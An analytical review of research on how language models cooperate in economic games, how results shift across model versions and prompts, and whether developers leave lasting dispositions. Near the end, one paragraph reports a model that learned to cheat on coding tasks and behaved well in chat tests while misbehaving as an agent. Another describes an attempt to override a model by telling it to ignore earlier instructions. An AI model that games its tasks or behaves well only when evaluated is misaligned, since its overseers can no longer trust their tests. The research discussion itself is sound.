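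Cooperation rarely earns more than defection in such short matches. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. If a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average. A player who always cooperates then expects 4 points (3 × 1.33), while one who always defects expects 5.33, with 5 from the first round and 0.33 from later rounds. With a 25% chance, matches last four rounds on average, and always cooperating earns an average of 12 points compared with 8 for always defecting. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore mostly cooperated only when cooperation earned more points. In a rare case where it cooperated in the short matches, it had wrongly calculated that they would last four rounds.

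GPT-4o Mini kept cooperating in the short matches and soon died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so that result rests on 194 decisions in a single tournament. It is more credible because GPT-4o cooperated in 94% of single-round games in Xie and colleagues' data and in 95% in Li and Shirado's. Tewolde and colleagues found that more recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played once. Payne and Alloui-Cros's finding was probably right about OpenAI's models of that period that answered without reasoning first, but is now out of date.

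The contrast between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini may be due to reasoning rather than to which company made each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash by default reasons privately before it answers, which GPT-4o Mini cannot do. Li and Shirado found a similar gap between two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version.

### The same claim tested on later versions

GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also appear in Affonso's 2026 data, so the effect of the protocol can be separated from the effect of the version.

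| Model | Payne and Alloui-Cros, 10% chance of ending | Affonso |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 87.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | – | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 56.8% |

The two older models cooperated 37 and 57 points less in Affonso's games than in Payne and Alloui-Cros's. Both studies probably used the same weights for GPT-4o Mini, because OpenAI's retirement schedule lists only one snapshot of the text model, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. Most of that model's gap must therefore come from differences in protocol. Affonso's rates average over ten kinds of game, and the opponents included uncooperative language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros used one game with an uncertain end, and most of their opponents rewarded cooperation.

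Nearly half of the 81-point fall from GPT-4o Mini's 87.6% in 2025 to GPT-5 Mini's 6.3% in 2026 comes from the change of protocol. The other 44 points are the difference between the two models on Affonso's test.

The order of the companies is more informative than their cooperation rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in both studies, even though the second used a new protocol. The order reversed in the next generation, where Gemini 3 Flash cooperated about 50 points more than GPT-5 Mini. This is the clearest case of a published result that successor models did not reproduce. Among the larger models, the order changed with each release. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.4 cooperated more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

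The finding that Gemini models rarely cooperate after being exploited has held up better in later versions. In the tournament with the newer pair and a 10% chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 3.4% of the time after its opponent had exploited it, compared with 15.5% for GPT-4o Mini. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash almost never cooperated after a defection. GPT-5 Mini also rarely did, so the trait no longer clearly distinguishes the two companies' models.

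*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extended Willis and colleagues' strategy tournaments to newer models and cited Payne and Alloui-Cros as independent support for the view that Gemini models are aggressive and OpenAI models are cooperative. This support is limited because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their agreement about that model shows that it behaved similarly on two tests, not that Google's next model behaved the same way.

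### Claude, Gemini and GPT in the donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ranked the companies differently, finding the most cooperation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Gemini 1.5 Flash, and then GPT-4o.

In the donor game, 12 copies of one model each start with 10 units. In every round, the players form pairs, and one player in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Players never meet the same partner again, so they can't repay a gift or punish a refusal directly. Instead, a donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Players end the 12 rounds with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives.

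Each player writes a strategy before the game. The richer half survive, and six new players read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times per model.

GPT-4o's average winnings fell over the generations in all five runs. Several Gemini runs improved and then collapsed. Claude built up cooperation in three runs and failed to in two. Its first generation gave away 50 to 54% on average in the successful runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs, so small differences at the start may have decided the outcome.

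Five runs are too few to compare versions reliably. If a new Claude model had the same 60% chance of success in each run that the old model's record suggests, it would still succeed in two or fewer of five runs about 32% of the time, so a researcher could easily report a decline when the success rate had not changed.

Zúñiga Bolívar found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four models in 2026, and suggested that the difference from the donor game shows the influence of model generation. But the two studies differ in much more than the versions:

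- The 2026 study used a two-player prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, in which players can punish each other directly.
- Its prompts asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, whereas Vallinder and Hughes told every player to maximize its own units.
- Its simulation copied strategies from a fixed set, whereas donor-game players rewrote their predecessors' advice, so a slight lean toward or away from generosity could build up over ten generations.
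- GPT-5.4 Mini is from a smaller tier than GPT-4o.

The protocol affects the results even when the models stay the same. Willis and colleagues had already run the strategy tournament with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the models in the donor game. Averaged over the three prompts, cooperative strategies took over balanced populations in 47% of runs for Claude and 46% for GPT-4o. The large gap between these models in the donor game had therefore almost disappeared in the tournament before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Mini.

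GPT-5.4 Mini's first place also depends on the prompt. Its cooperative strategies won 70% of runs when the model criticized and rewrote them, far more than any other model's. With the prompt that disguised the game as a real situation, they won 45%, slightly less than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model also doesn't cooperate in every setting. In a sample answer in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), it defected in a prisoner's dilemma against a player described as fully similar to it, reasoning that both players would do the same. One answer doesn't show how often the model defects, but it does show that ranking as "most cooperative" on one test predicts little about another.

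A direct test would run GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini in the same donor game. Five runs of all three original models cost only about $86.

### Why GPT-4 and GPT-4o cannot be compared across two papers

The most extreme pair of results appears to show a change from selfish to generous behavior. In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) report that ChatGPT-4.0 almost always defected in a prisoner's dilemma with stakes in Japanese yen, while Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o cooperated 94% of the time.

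Polachek and colleagues copied an experiment with 162 Japanese students. Each player has 100, 200 or 400 yen and either keeps it or sends it to the other player, who receives double. Both players double their money if both send, and end with what they had if both keep. If only one sends, that player ends with nothing and the other ends with three times the starting amount.

The 2024 working paper *Homo-Silicus* queried each model as 400 separate "subjects", each playing three games with different stakes. With one wording, ChatGPT-4.0 cooperated in 7 to 9% of games. With a second wording, which presented the same payoffs as a choice between "Strategy A" and "Strategy B", it never cooperated in nearly 1,200 valid answers.

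These figures can't be combined with Xie and colleagues' 94% to measure drift, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models, not snapshots of one. "ChatGPT-4.0" doesn't identify a snapshot either, so the starting point of the supposed change is unknown. The methods also differed. Polachek and colleagues told the model to imagine that it was a Japanese college student and not to explain its answer. They had it play three games in a row, and ChatGPT-4.0 cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the stakes. Xie and colleagues collected 50 independent answers with different instructions.

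GPT-4o may really cooperate more than GPT-4 did. Lorè and Heydari also found that GPT-4 mostly defected in single-round games, and Li and Shirado's cooperation rate for GPT-4o was close to Xie and colleagues'. But a comparison within Xie and colleagues' data would be better evidence, because the data cover two dated GPT-4 snapshots and GPT-4o in the same game.

Results reported under one model name can support opposite descriptions of its behavior. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), gpt-4o-2024-08-06 often cooperated in a sequential prisoner's dilemma even after the first player had defected. In the donor game, populations of GPT-4o ended in mutual defection. If these results had been reported for two successive models, many readers would have attributed the difference to a change between versions.

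### Models in place of human participants

Some researchers use language models as inexpensive substitutes for people in surveys and experiments. They usually check first that a model reproduces a known human result, then use it to predict a new one. A successful check applies only to the snapshot they tested, so each new version needs its own check. Results like those in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) come from particular models on particular dates, although the title refers to language models in general.

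Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tested eight models 1,000 times each in a game where two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People typically carry this reasoning three steps, to 17.

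GPT-4 and most of the other models usually asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's answers covered the whole range and varied even more than people's. A researcher who upgraded from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would therefore have replaced a varied set of simulated participants with a nearly uniform one. Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead when prompted in Chinese than in English.

Some matches with human behavior are artifacts of the experimental design. In the original yen experiment, people cooperated less as the stakes rose. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.0 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated less with each successive game, so they seem to respond to money as people do if the stakes rise from game to game, and in the opposite way if the stakes fall. A researcher who used only the rising order could have published a successful replication that would fail on the same model snapshot with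 the order reversed.

Collecting more simulated participants' answers from one snapshot, even four hundred, gives a more precise estimate of how that snapshot answers one prompt, but not of how other versions or a population of people would answer.

Publication delays add to the problem. The final version of *Homo-silicus* appeared on December 29, 2025 and described ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.0, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as the current major models. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1. The paper's warning against relying on simulated participants applies regardless of the models' age, but its cooperation rates depend on the versions tested.

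### When the original model is gone

OpenAI is withdrawing most of its models that appear in these studies. The table uses OpenAI's schedule from November 2026 and, for models no longer listed there, two less authoritative sources. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide from an outside website, lists GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo among that year's shutdowns. A user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* gives the shutdown date for gpt-4-0125-preview.

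| Model | Research that used it | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Early tournaments, yen games | 2026 |
| GPT-4, snapshot unknown | Yen games | Probably 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | Comparison of GPT-4 checkpoints | March 26, 2026 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Nano | Affonso's 38 games | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 | Sequential dilemmas, probably donor game | January 14, 2027 |
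| GPT-4o Mini | Later tournaments, Affonso's games | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Written strategies | No date listed |

Once GPT-3.5 Turbo is shut down, no outsider can check whether it would again cooperate in 80% of rounds. A different result from a newer model would not show that the original result was wrong.

OpenAI promises in its policy to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave six months for GPT-5 Mini and Nano, but only three for GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1.

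The date a researcher loses access to a model also depends on how they reached it. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026). The alias chatgpt-4o-latest was due to be removed from the API on February 16, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reported, while the dated snapshots remained.

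It isn't always clear which model counts as the successor. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a customer preparing for the end of GPT-5 Mini mentioned gpt-5.4-mini as the recommended replacement, but by November OpenAI recommended gpt-6.1-terra. The customer also asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated snapshot ended. Under the November schedule, both end on the same day.

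OpenAI recommends a single model, gpt-6-luna, as the replacement for both GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of decisions and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5%. Luna's rate in those games must differ from at least one of these by more than 24 points, so some customers who follow the recommendation will get a model that plays quite differently from their old one.

### What would make results easier to repeat

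Many studies don't give exact version names, although doing so is easy. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave a dated version name for Claude 3 Haiku but not for GPT-4o Mini. Xie and colleagues gave dated names for most of their models but listed one as gemini-1.5-pro-latest, an alias. Even *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), an audit of how sensitive such experiments are to their design, uses undated names such as gpt-5.2 for its prisoner's dilemma models. If a provider offers only an alias, the test dates are the best substitute. An exact name lets later readers identify the model a researcher tested, but they can't repeat the test if the model is no longer available.

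Archived outputs can still be analyzed after a model is no longer available, though they can't show how it would have responded to a new prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros published almost 32,000 decisions, covering every move and the reasoning behind it. Affonso's round-by-round data are also public, and both collections include games against tit-for-tat with the same payoffs. Comparing GPT-4o Mini's play against tit-for-tat in the two studies would show how much of the 37-point gap comes from the choice of games and opponents.

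Open weights are the best solution to the problem of access. A researcher who keeps a copy can run the same model years later with any prompt, as long as the software and settings are also the same. DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in *Homo-silicus* with public weights, although Polachek and colleagues used it through DeepSeek's API. But repeating an experiment on an open model can't confirm a claim about GPT or Claude, which many companies use.

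Fine-tuning a closed model doesn't keep a result reproducible, because the fine-tuned model shuts down with the model it was built on. Of all the methods that Gao and colleagues tried, only fine-tuning GPT-4o on human answers reproduced the human pattern in the shekel game. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will also no longer let customers create new fine-tuned models through its self-service platform.

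For closed models, the most useful step is to run the old and new versions side by side, with a null test, before the old one is shut down. OpenAI advises customers to make a similar comparison before they switch. Researchers can run this comparison for GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini on the standard API only until December 11, 2026. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated access after a shutdown, but few academic teams could count on getting it.

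Researchers need to plan runs of the earlier model from the start. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledged that only a new run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could show whether its successor handled noise better, but decided against one because the original plan didn't include it and adding an experiment to settle one uncertain result could have biased the study. That objection is fair when researchers choose extra tests after seeing the data, but it doesn't apply when the original plan includes the predecessor.

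Running two versions side by side shows whether they differ. Testing a claim about a company's models in general requires several versions of each tier, including versions released after the claim. Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded almost 32,000 decisions from only five models: two from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Another 32,000 decisions from the same five models would have made the rates more precise but would not have improved predictions of GPT-5 Mini's behavior.

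## Whether any disposition belongs to the developer

A disposition belongs to a developer rather than to one version if the developer's models differ less from each other than from other developers' models, and if an earlier version helps to predict the next. Persistence across versions isn't enough, because models from every developer can share a trait.

Affonso concludes that the developer's identity is the dominant predictor of cooperation, explaining more of the variance than a model's size, generation or use of reasoning. The supplementary table cited for this claim lists an average and a range for each developer, but no shares of variance. The shares below, calculated from the published cooperation rates, are not in Affonso's paper and give the claim little support.

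### Cooperation rates within and between developers

Eleven of the small models that Affonso tested under one design come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Developer | Cooperation rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | 22.34% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, 2.5 Flash 28.5%, 2.5 Flash with reasoning 26.5%, 3 Flash 56.8% | 30.03% |
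| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8%, the same with reasoning 39.3% | 39.55% |

Two small models from the same developer differ by 24.0 percentage points on average, and two from different developers differ by 21.2. Sharing a developer therefore doesn't make small models more alike, so they fail the first test.

The share of variance gives the same answer. The average of all 11 rates is 28.26%. To find how much of the spread lies between developers, take each developer's distance from that average, square it and multiply by its number of models:

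5 × (22.34 − 28.26)² + 4 × (30.03 − 28.26)² + 2 × (39.55 − 28.26)² ≈ 443

The squared distances of the 11 individual rates from the same average total about 3,433, so developer identity explains about 13% of the variance (443 ÷ 3,433).

Even 13% overstates the developer's influence. With so few models per developer, the averages would differ by chance even if the developer made no difference, and the expected share would then be 20% (the number of developers minus one, divided by the number of models minus one, or 2 ÷ 10). More than half of the 443 also comes from Anthropic's two entries, which are the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Counting that model and Gemini 2.5 Flash once each lowers the share to about 10%. Keeping all the entries except OpenAI's Nano models, in case their size affects the result, lowers it to 5%.

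The small models do no better on the second test. In the five cases where one small model succeeded another in the same tier, the older model's rate differed from the newer one's by 21.2 points on average, while the average rate of the other ten models differed from it by 19.3. When the larger models were included, the predecessor's rate was hardly a better guide than the overall average.

The larger models, which played only fixed strategies, look quite different at first.

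| Models | Average gap, same developer | Average gap, different developers | Variance explained by developer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 small models | 24.0 points | 21.2 points | 13% | 20% |
| 9 larger models | 9.0 points | 24.2 points | 69% | 25% |
| 5 larger models from OpenAI and Google | 20.5 points | 14.5 points | 3% | 25% |

Developer identity explains most of the variance in how often the nine larger models cooperated, but only because Anthropic's four were so similar to each other and cooperated so much more than the rest. Among the other five, it explains almost nothing, and knowing that a model came from OpenAI rather than Google would not have helped to predict its cooperation rate.

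Affonso's claim covers all 25 models and seven developers. In that larger set, developer identity explains 40% of the variance, compared with 25% expected by chance. Dividing the models into the 16 small ones and the 9 larger ones explains 36%, compared with 4% by chance. After a standard correction for the number of groups, the figures are 20% for developer and 33% for size. The 33% doesn't reflect size alone, because the two size groups faced different opponents, but it still contradicts the claim that the developer matters more than any other feature of a model.

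The tournaments of written strategies allow a similar check. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) calls the developer, rather than the generation, the strongest correlate of the outcome, and gives results for two new models and their predecessors under 12 combinations of prompt, starting population and noise. On average across these conditions, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate of aggressive takeovers differed by 11.1 points from that of its predecessor, GPT-4o, and by 8.3 points from that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate differed by about 9 points from those of both older models. The figures for the older models come from only 100 runs each, so the ranking is uncertain, but if there were a strong developer trait, each new model should have been closest to its own predecessor.

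### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's larger models are the best evidence in Affonso's data for a disposition that belongs to a developer. Across two tiers and two versions, their four cooperation rates are within 2.5 points of each other. Affonso also found that Claude models write about their choices in similar ways.

To measure this, Affonso sampled 41,520 passages that the models and nine fixed strategies produced alongside their moves. A program turned each passage into a list of numbers based on how often each word appeared in it, giving less weight to words that appear in many passages. The average of a model's lists gives its position, and models that use similar words lie close together.

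The silhouette score then compares two distances for each model. If *a* is its average distance from its developer's other models and *b* is its distance from other developers' models, the score is:

s = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

Scores range from −1 to 1. A model at a distance of 0.2 from its siblings (the same developer's other models) and 0.4 from other developers' models scores 0.5. The six Claude entries averaged 0.48, so a typical Claude model was about half as far from its siblings as from other developers' models. OpenAI's small models scored between −0.54 and −0.68, so each was closer to other developers' models than to its siblings. The overall score was 0.001, which indicates essentially no clustering by developer.

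The contrast is probably real, but OpenAI's scores may exaggerate it. Affonso's supplement defines *b* as the average distance to all other developers' models, whereas the usual silhouette score uses only the nearest other group. Under the supplement's definition, OpenAI's models would be about two and a half times as far from each other as from other developers' models. That is hard to reconcile with Affonso's finding that, with Anthropic left out, models from the same developer were on average exactly as far apart as models from different developers. Most of those same-developer pairs are OpenAI's, so the scores probably use the nearest group instead. In that case, an OpenAI model gets a negative score if it is closer on average to the models of any one of the six other developers than to OpenAI's other models, and three of those six have only one model in the study.

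Models that use similar wording also don't necessarily use similar strategies. Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to the Anthropic cluster, but it cooperated about 30 points less often than the larger Claude models, partly because it faced tougher opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Its more frequent use of the word could reflect a concern for fairness or just a habit of mentioning it.

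Developers shape their models' manner separately from the content of their answers. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit, *Feedback Forensics*, that measures traits such as verbosity, confidence and friendliness. In one example, several models correctly explain what HTTP stands for, but GPT-5.5 does it concisely while the Claude and Mistral models use more bold text and emojis. A program that compares vocabulary could group models by such habits even if they played every game differently.

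A more basic objection is that the OpenAI models cover a longer period. They run from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, while the Anthropic models span only versions 4.5 to 4.6, so OpenAI had many more opportunities to change its training. The difference in spread between the two families partly reflects the time each one covers.

Comparing steps of similar size partly answers this objection. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, cooperation rose by 1.9 points for Sonnet and 1.1 for Opus. It rose by 25.4 points between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and fell by 20.5 between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. All four comparisons used the same design, and the OpenAI and Google changes are too large to be sampling noise alone. Anthropic's models were therefore steadier over one small update, which is some evidence of a stable training process but little evidence of what happens when Anthropic builds a new generation.

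The stable rates may also reflect a simple strategy that other developers' models could share. Given the moves Opus 4.6 faced, a program that cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move would have cooperated in about 75% of rounds. All four larger Claude models cooperated at close to that rate because they mostly followed the same strategy.

The evidence from earlier Claude versions is weaker. De Melo and colleagues measured almost identical rates for Claude 3.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but their design pushed any reciprocating model toward 50%. Claude models from the same generation also behave differently in some games. If the published API names are right, Sonnet 4.5 gave away 39% in the rupee dictator game and Opus 4.5 gave away only 4%.

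Affonso reports that trust also differs by developer. On an index from 0 to 1, Anthropic's models averaged 0.57, Google's 0.44 and OpenAI's 0.40. Meta's only model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.59 but cooperated in only 19.9% of decisions. High trust is therefore not specific to Anthropic, and it does not reliably indicate cooperation.

### Whether reciprocity lasts longer than the average rate

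A model's cooperation rate depends on its opponents, so how it responds to them might be a more durable trait. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent did, a measure of reciprocity. Across the ten steps from one version to the next within a tier, reciprocity changed by 25.0 points on average and the overall cooperation rate by 18.6, so reciprocity was no steadier. The average for all 25 models, which was off by 24.4 points, predicted a successor's reciprocity slightly better than its predecessor's reciprocity did.

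A model's developer doesn't explain how often it returned cooperation. Among the 11 small models, developer identity accounts for 21% of the variance, almost exactly what chance would produce. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 68.5% was closer to the rates of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash (70.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (64.8%) than to Claude Opus 4.6's (92.8%).

Affonso's labels for styles of play, such as "strict reciprocator" and "unconditional defector", were just as unstable, changing in seven of the ten steps. GPT-4.1 was a strict reciprocator, GPT-5.3 a weak one and GPT-5.4 a strict one again. The Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Gemini Pro pairs kept their labels, and each covers only a small update.

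Models' responses to defection have changed less between versions. Of the 20 entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all except GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning cooperated less than 10% of the time after an opponent defected. A customer can reasonably expect the next version from any of these companies to answer defection with defection in the same kind of game. This meets the second test, persistence across versions, but because all three companies' models do it, it fails the first test of distinguishing one developer from another.

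Cooperation in the last round distinguishes developers better than any other pattern in the data. In Affonso's round-by-round figures, the four larger Claude models cooperated in 32% to 59% of last rounds, while the five OpenAI and Google models listed almost never did. But in the test by de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 3 also cooperated to the end with some opponents, so the trait doesn't separate Anthropic from Google under all conditions.

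Last-round defection is also fairly new in OpenAI's models. In the ten-round games of Pal and colleagues, GPT-4o cooperated to the end and GPT-5 did not. An observer in 2024 could have thought that cooperating in the last round was typical of OpenAI. Before treating such cooperation as typical of Anthropic, researchers should check whether it appears in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The test would be easy to run because Affonso's code is public. If the trait is typical of Anthropic, both models should cooperate in a clear majority of last rounds when the opponent has cooperated throughout.

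### Moral and survey values across versions

Researchers have followed more versions with questionnaires than with games. If a developer gave its models lasting values, these might show up in answers about right and wrong even when the models' play in games varied. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Naser that traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models, and notes that neither it nor similar studies report the smallest change they could detect. Without that figure, readers can't tell a small change in values from noise.

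In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They scored the answers on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, security and stimulation, and compared the results with a survey of about 95,000 people. They also sorted the people into five types and found which type each model most resembled.

OpenAI's models look very consistent in this test. All six in the main table, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, scored highest on stimulation and most resembled the same human type, which includes only about a tenth of people. Their distances from the average person ranged from 0.95 to 1.14, compared with an average of 0.53 for people. Taken alone, these results could suggest that OpenAI has the most stable training of any company, but the cooperation rates suggest the opposite.

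But DeepSeek's chat model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 also scored highest on stimulation and matched the same human type. GPT-5's distance from the average person (0.974) was closer to Kimi K2's (0.945) than to GPT-3.5 Turbo's (1.079), though this comparison is rough because two models can be equally far from people in different directions. Still, many leading models seem to share the traits that stay consistent across OpenAI's models. Anthropic's two models in the table, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, belong to the same generation but had different top values and matched different human types.

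Zhang and colleagues report that successive releases in one family have different value profiles, and they call the model version essential information in any evaluation of values. They also found that answers within the GPT, Qwen and Llama families became less varied in later generations. Less variation could make a new version easier to measure without making it resemble its predecessor.

Other studies disagree about how much moral judgments vary. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models rely on different moral foundations (broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty), and that the differences grow as models become more capable. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found stable moral profiles, with a few exceptions.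 Their result doesn't favor the developer hypothesis either, because the profiles were similar across models as well as within them.

Open models also change from one generation to the next. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations from each of four families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five trustworthiness benchmarks. They used three prompt templates per benchmark and made 36,000 measurements. The average change between neighboring generations was well above what they would expect from noise, and the result held when they left out any one benchmark or family. Large changes between generations are evidence against stability, but developers could still differ from each other by more.

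Some biases neither track the developer nor change steadily across versions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how the form of a yes-or-no moral question affects a model's answer. The strength of this bias depended on both model family and generation, but without a steady trend in either. It was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the older models. In one case, part of the bias halved within seven weeks under the same recorded model name, while a related measure stayed the same to three decimal places. If one named model can change this much, a difference between two versions may not come from the developer's training at all.

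Stable answers to moral questions would also be weak evidence about how a model plays. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A developer's models could similarly give the same survey answers in every version while their behavior in negotiations changed.

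### What training can leave behind

A developer's training may have lasting effects that don't appear in a model's usual answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that had reached the same preference through different sequences of post-training. The researchers then tried to reverse the preference, for instance by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer.

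Models with the same final preference did not lose it equally often. When the researchers tried to change a model's answers without altering its weights, the stability of the final preference depended largely on the preference from the first training stage. When they altered the weights, stability depended on whether later stages had changed that first preference.

This suggests that two versions could cooperate at the same rate but have different dispositions. Suppose an old model learned to cooperate in its first stage of post-training, and its successor learned to compete first and cooperate later. Both might cooperate in 70% of rounds under a neutral prompt, but the successor might be quicker to defect when a user asks it to bargain hard. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment involved value preferences, not games. Researchers could test it by adding a prompt that discourages each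 model's usual choice.

If a developer always trained its models in the same order, this resistance to pressure could outlast the cooperation rate. Outsiders would find that hard to confirm because developers seldom describe their training order in enough detail.

### Predictions that fail on the same model

Before comparing versions, it helps to know how well a model's play predicts its own play when the wording changes. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) call this behavioral portability in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They studied rewordings within each model, so their results don't measure drift between versions, but they do indicate how much of an apparent disposition comes from the prompt.

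They took seven games and wrote 40 versions of each, changing the story and style but not the payoffs. A player might be "Participant 365" in one version and "Employee 47" in another. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They varied the payoffs at random and recorded the model's choices under each wording.
2. They fitted a simple formula that predicted the choice from the payoffs, using data from several wordings.
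3. They fitted a second formula using only data from a wording left out of the first.
4. They used both formulas to predict choices under that left-out wording and compared the results.

If the model responded only to the payoffs, the two formulas should agree apart from noise. Dong and colleagues measured the disagreement with total variation distance, which compares how often each combination of predicted and actual choice occurs. The distance is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

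| Game | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choice between lotteries | 0.052 |
| Guessing a fraction of the group's average; two-player games shown as payoff tables | About 0.20 each |
| Public goods | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 |
| Dictator | 0.525 |
| Trust | 0.525 |

The average distance over all games was 0.349 for the four main models (GPT-4.1 Nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1). Part of this could be noise, since a distance estimated from a limited sample is rarely zero. But the low figure for lotteries shows that the method can give results close to zero.

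Results are least likely to carry over from one wording to another in the games that best reveal cooperation, generosity and trust. This makes developer traits hard to find even if they exist, because two versions can differ greatly under one wording and not at all under another.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average distance only from 0.373 to 0.326, and in the ultimatum game the distance rose. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well in the three games that Dong and colleagues gave it, but none of them involved sharing or trust. It remains unclear whether the social dispositions of reasoning models carry over better from one setting to another, and the large effect of prompt layout on GPT-5.2 in the prisoner's dilemma is a reason to doubt that they do.

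To test whether a disposition belongs to the developer, researchers should sample many prompt wordings, just as they sample many games. They could fit a formula to one version's play under many wordings and use it to predict the next version's play under new wordings. They would also need to predict that same play using a formula fitted to another developer's model. If the formula from the earlier version predicted clearly better, that would be evidence of a disposition that persists across versions and wordings.

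### Developers' own targets and measurements

Developers could provide the most direct evidence. A company could state how it wants its models to treat a negotiating partner, run the same games on every version and publish the results. Outsiders could then check how closely the models followed that aim, rather than guessing it from how they play.

Affonso wrote in 2026 that no current framework for deploying models tracks or guarantees stable strategic behavior across versions. OpenAI could add games to the update reports described earlier if it kept running old tests alongside new ones so that scores stayed comparable.

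Published principles would be weaker evidence than published results. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may resemble each other because of constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide the feedback used in training, but acknowledges that comparing finished models can't establish the cause. Even if a company kept the same principles, a new model might apply them differently, as two snapshots of GPT-3.5 played the same altruistic roles differently in Phelps and Russell's study.
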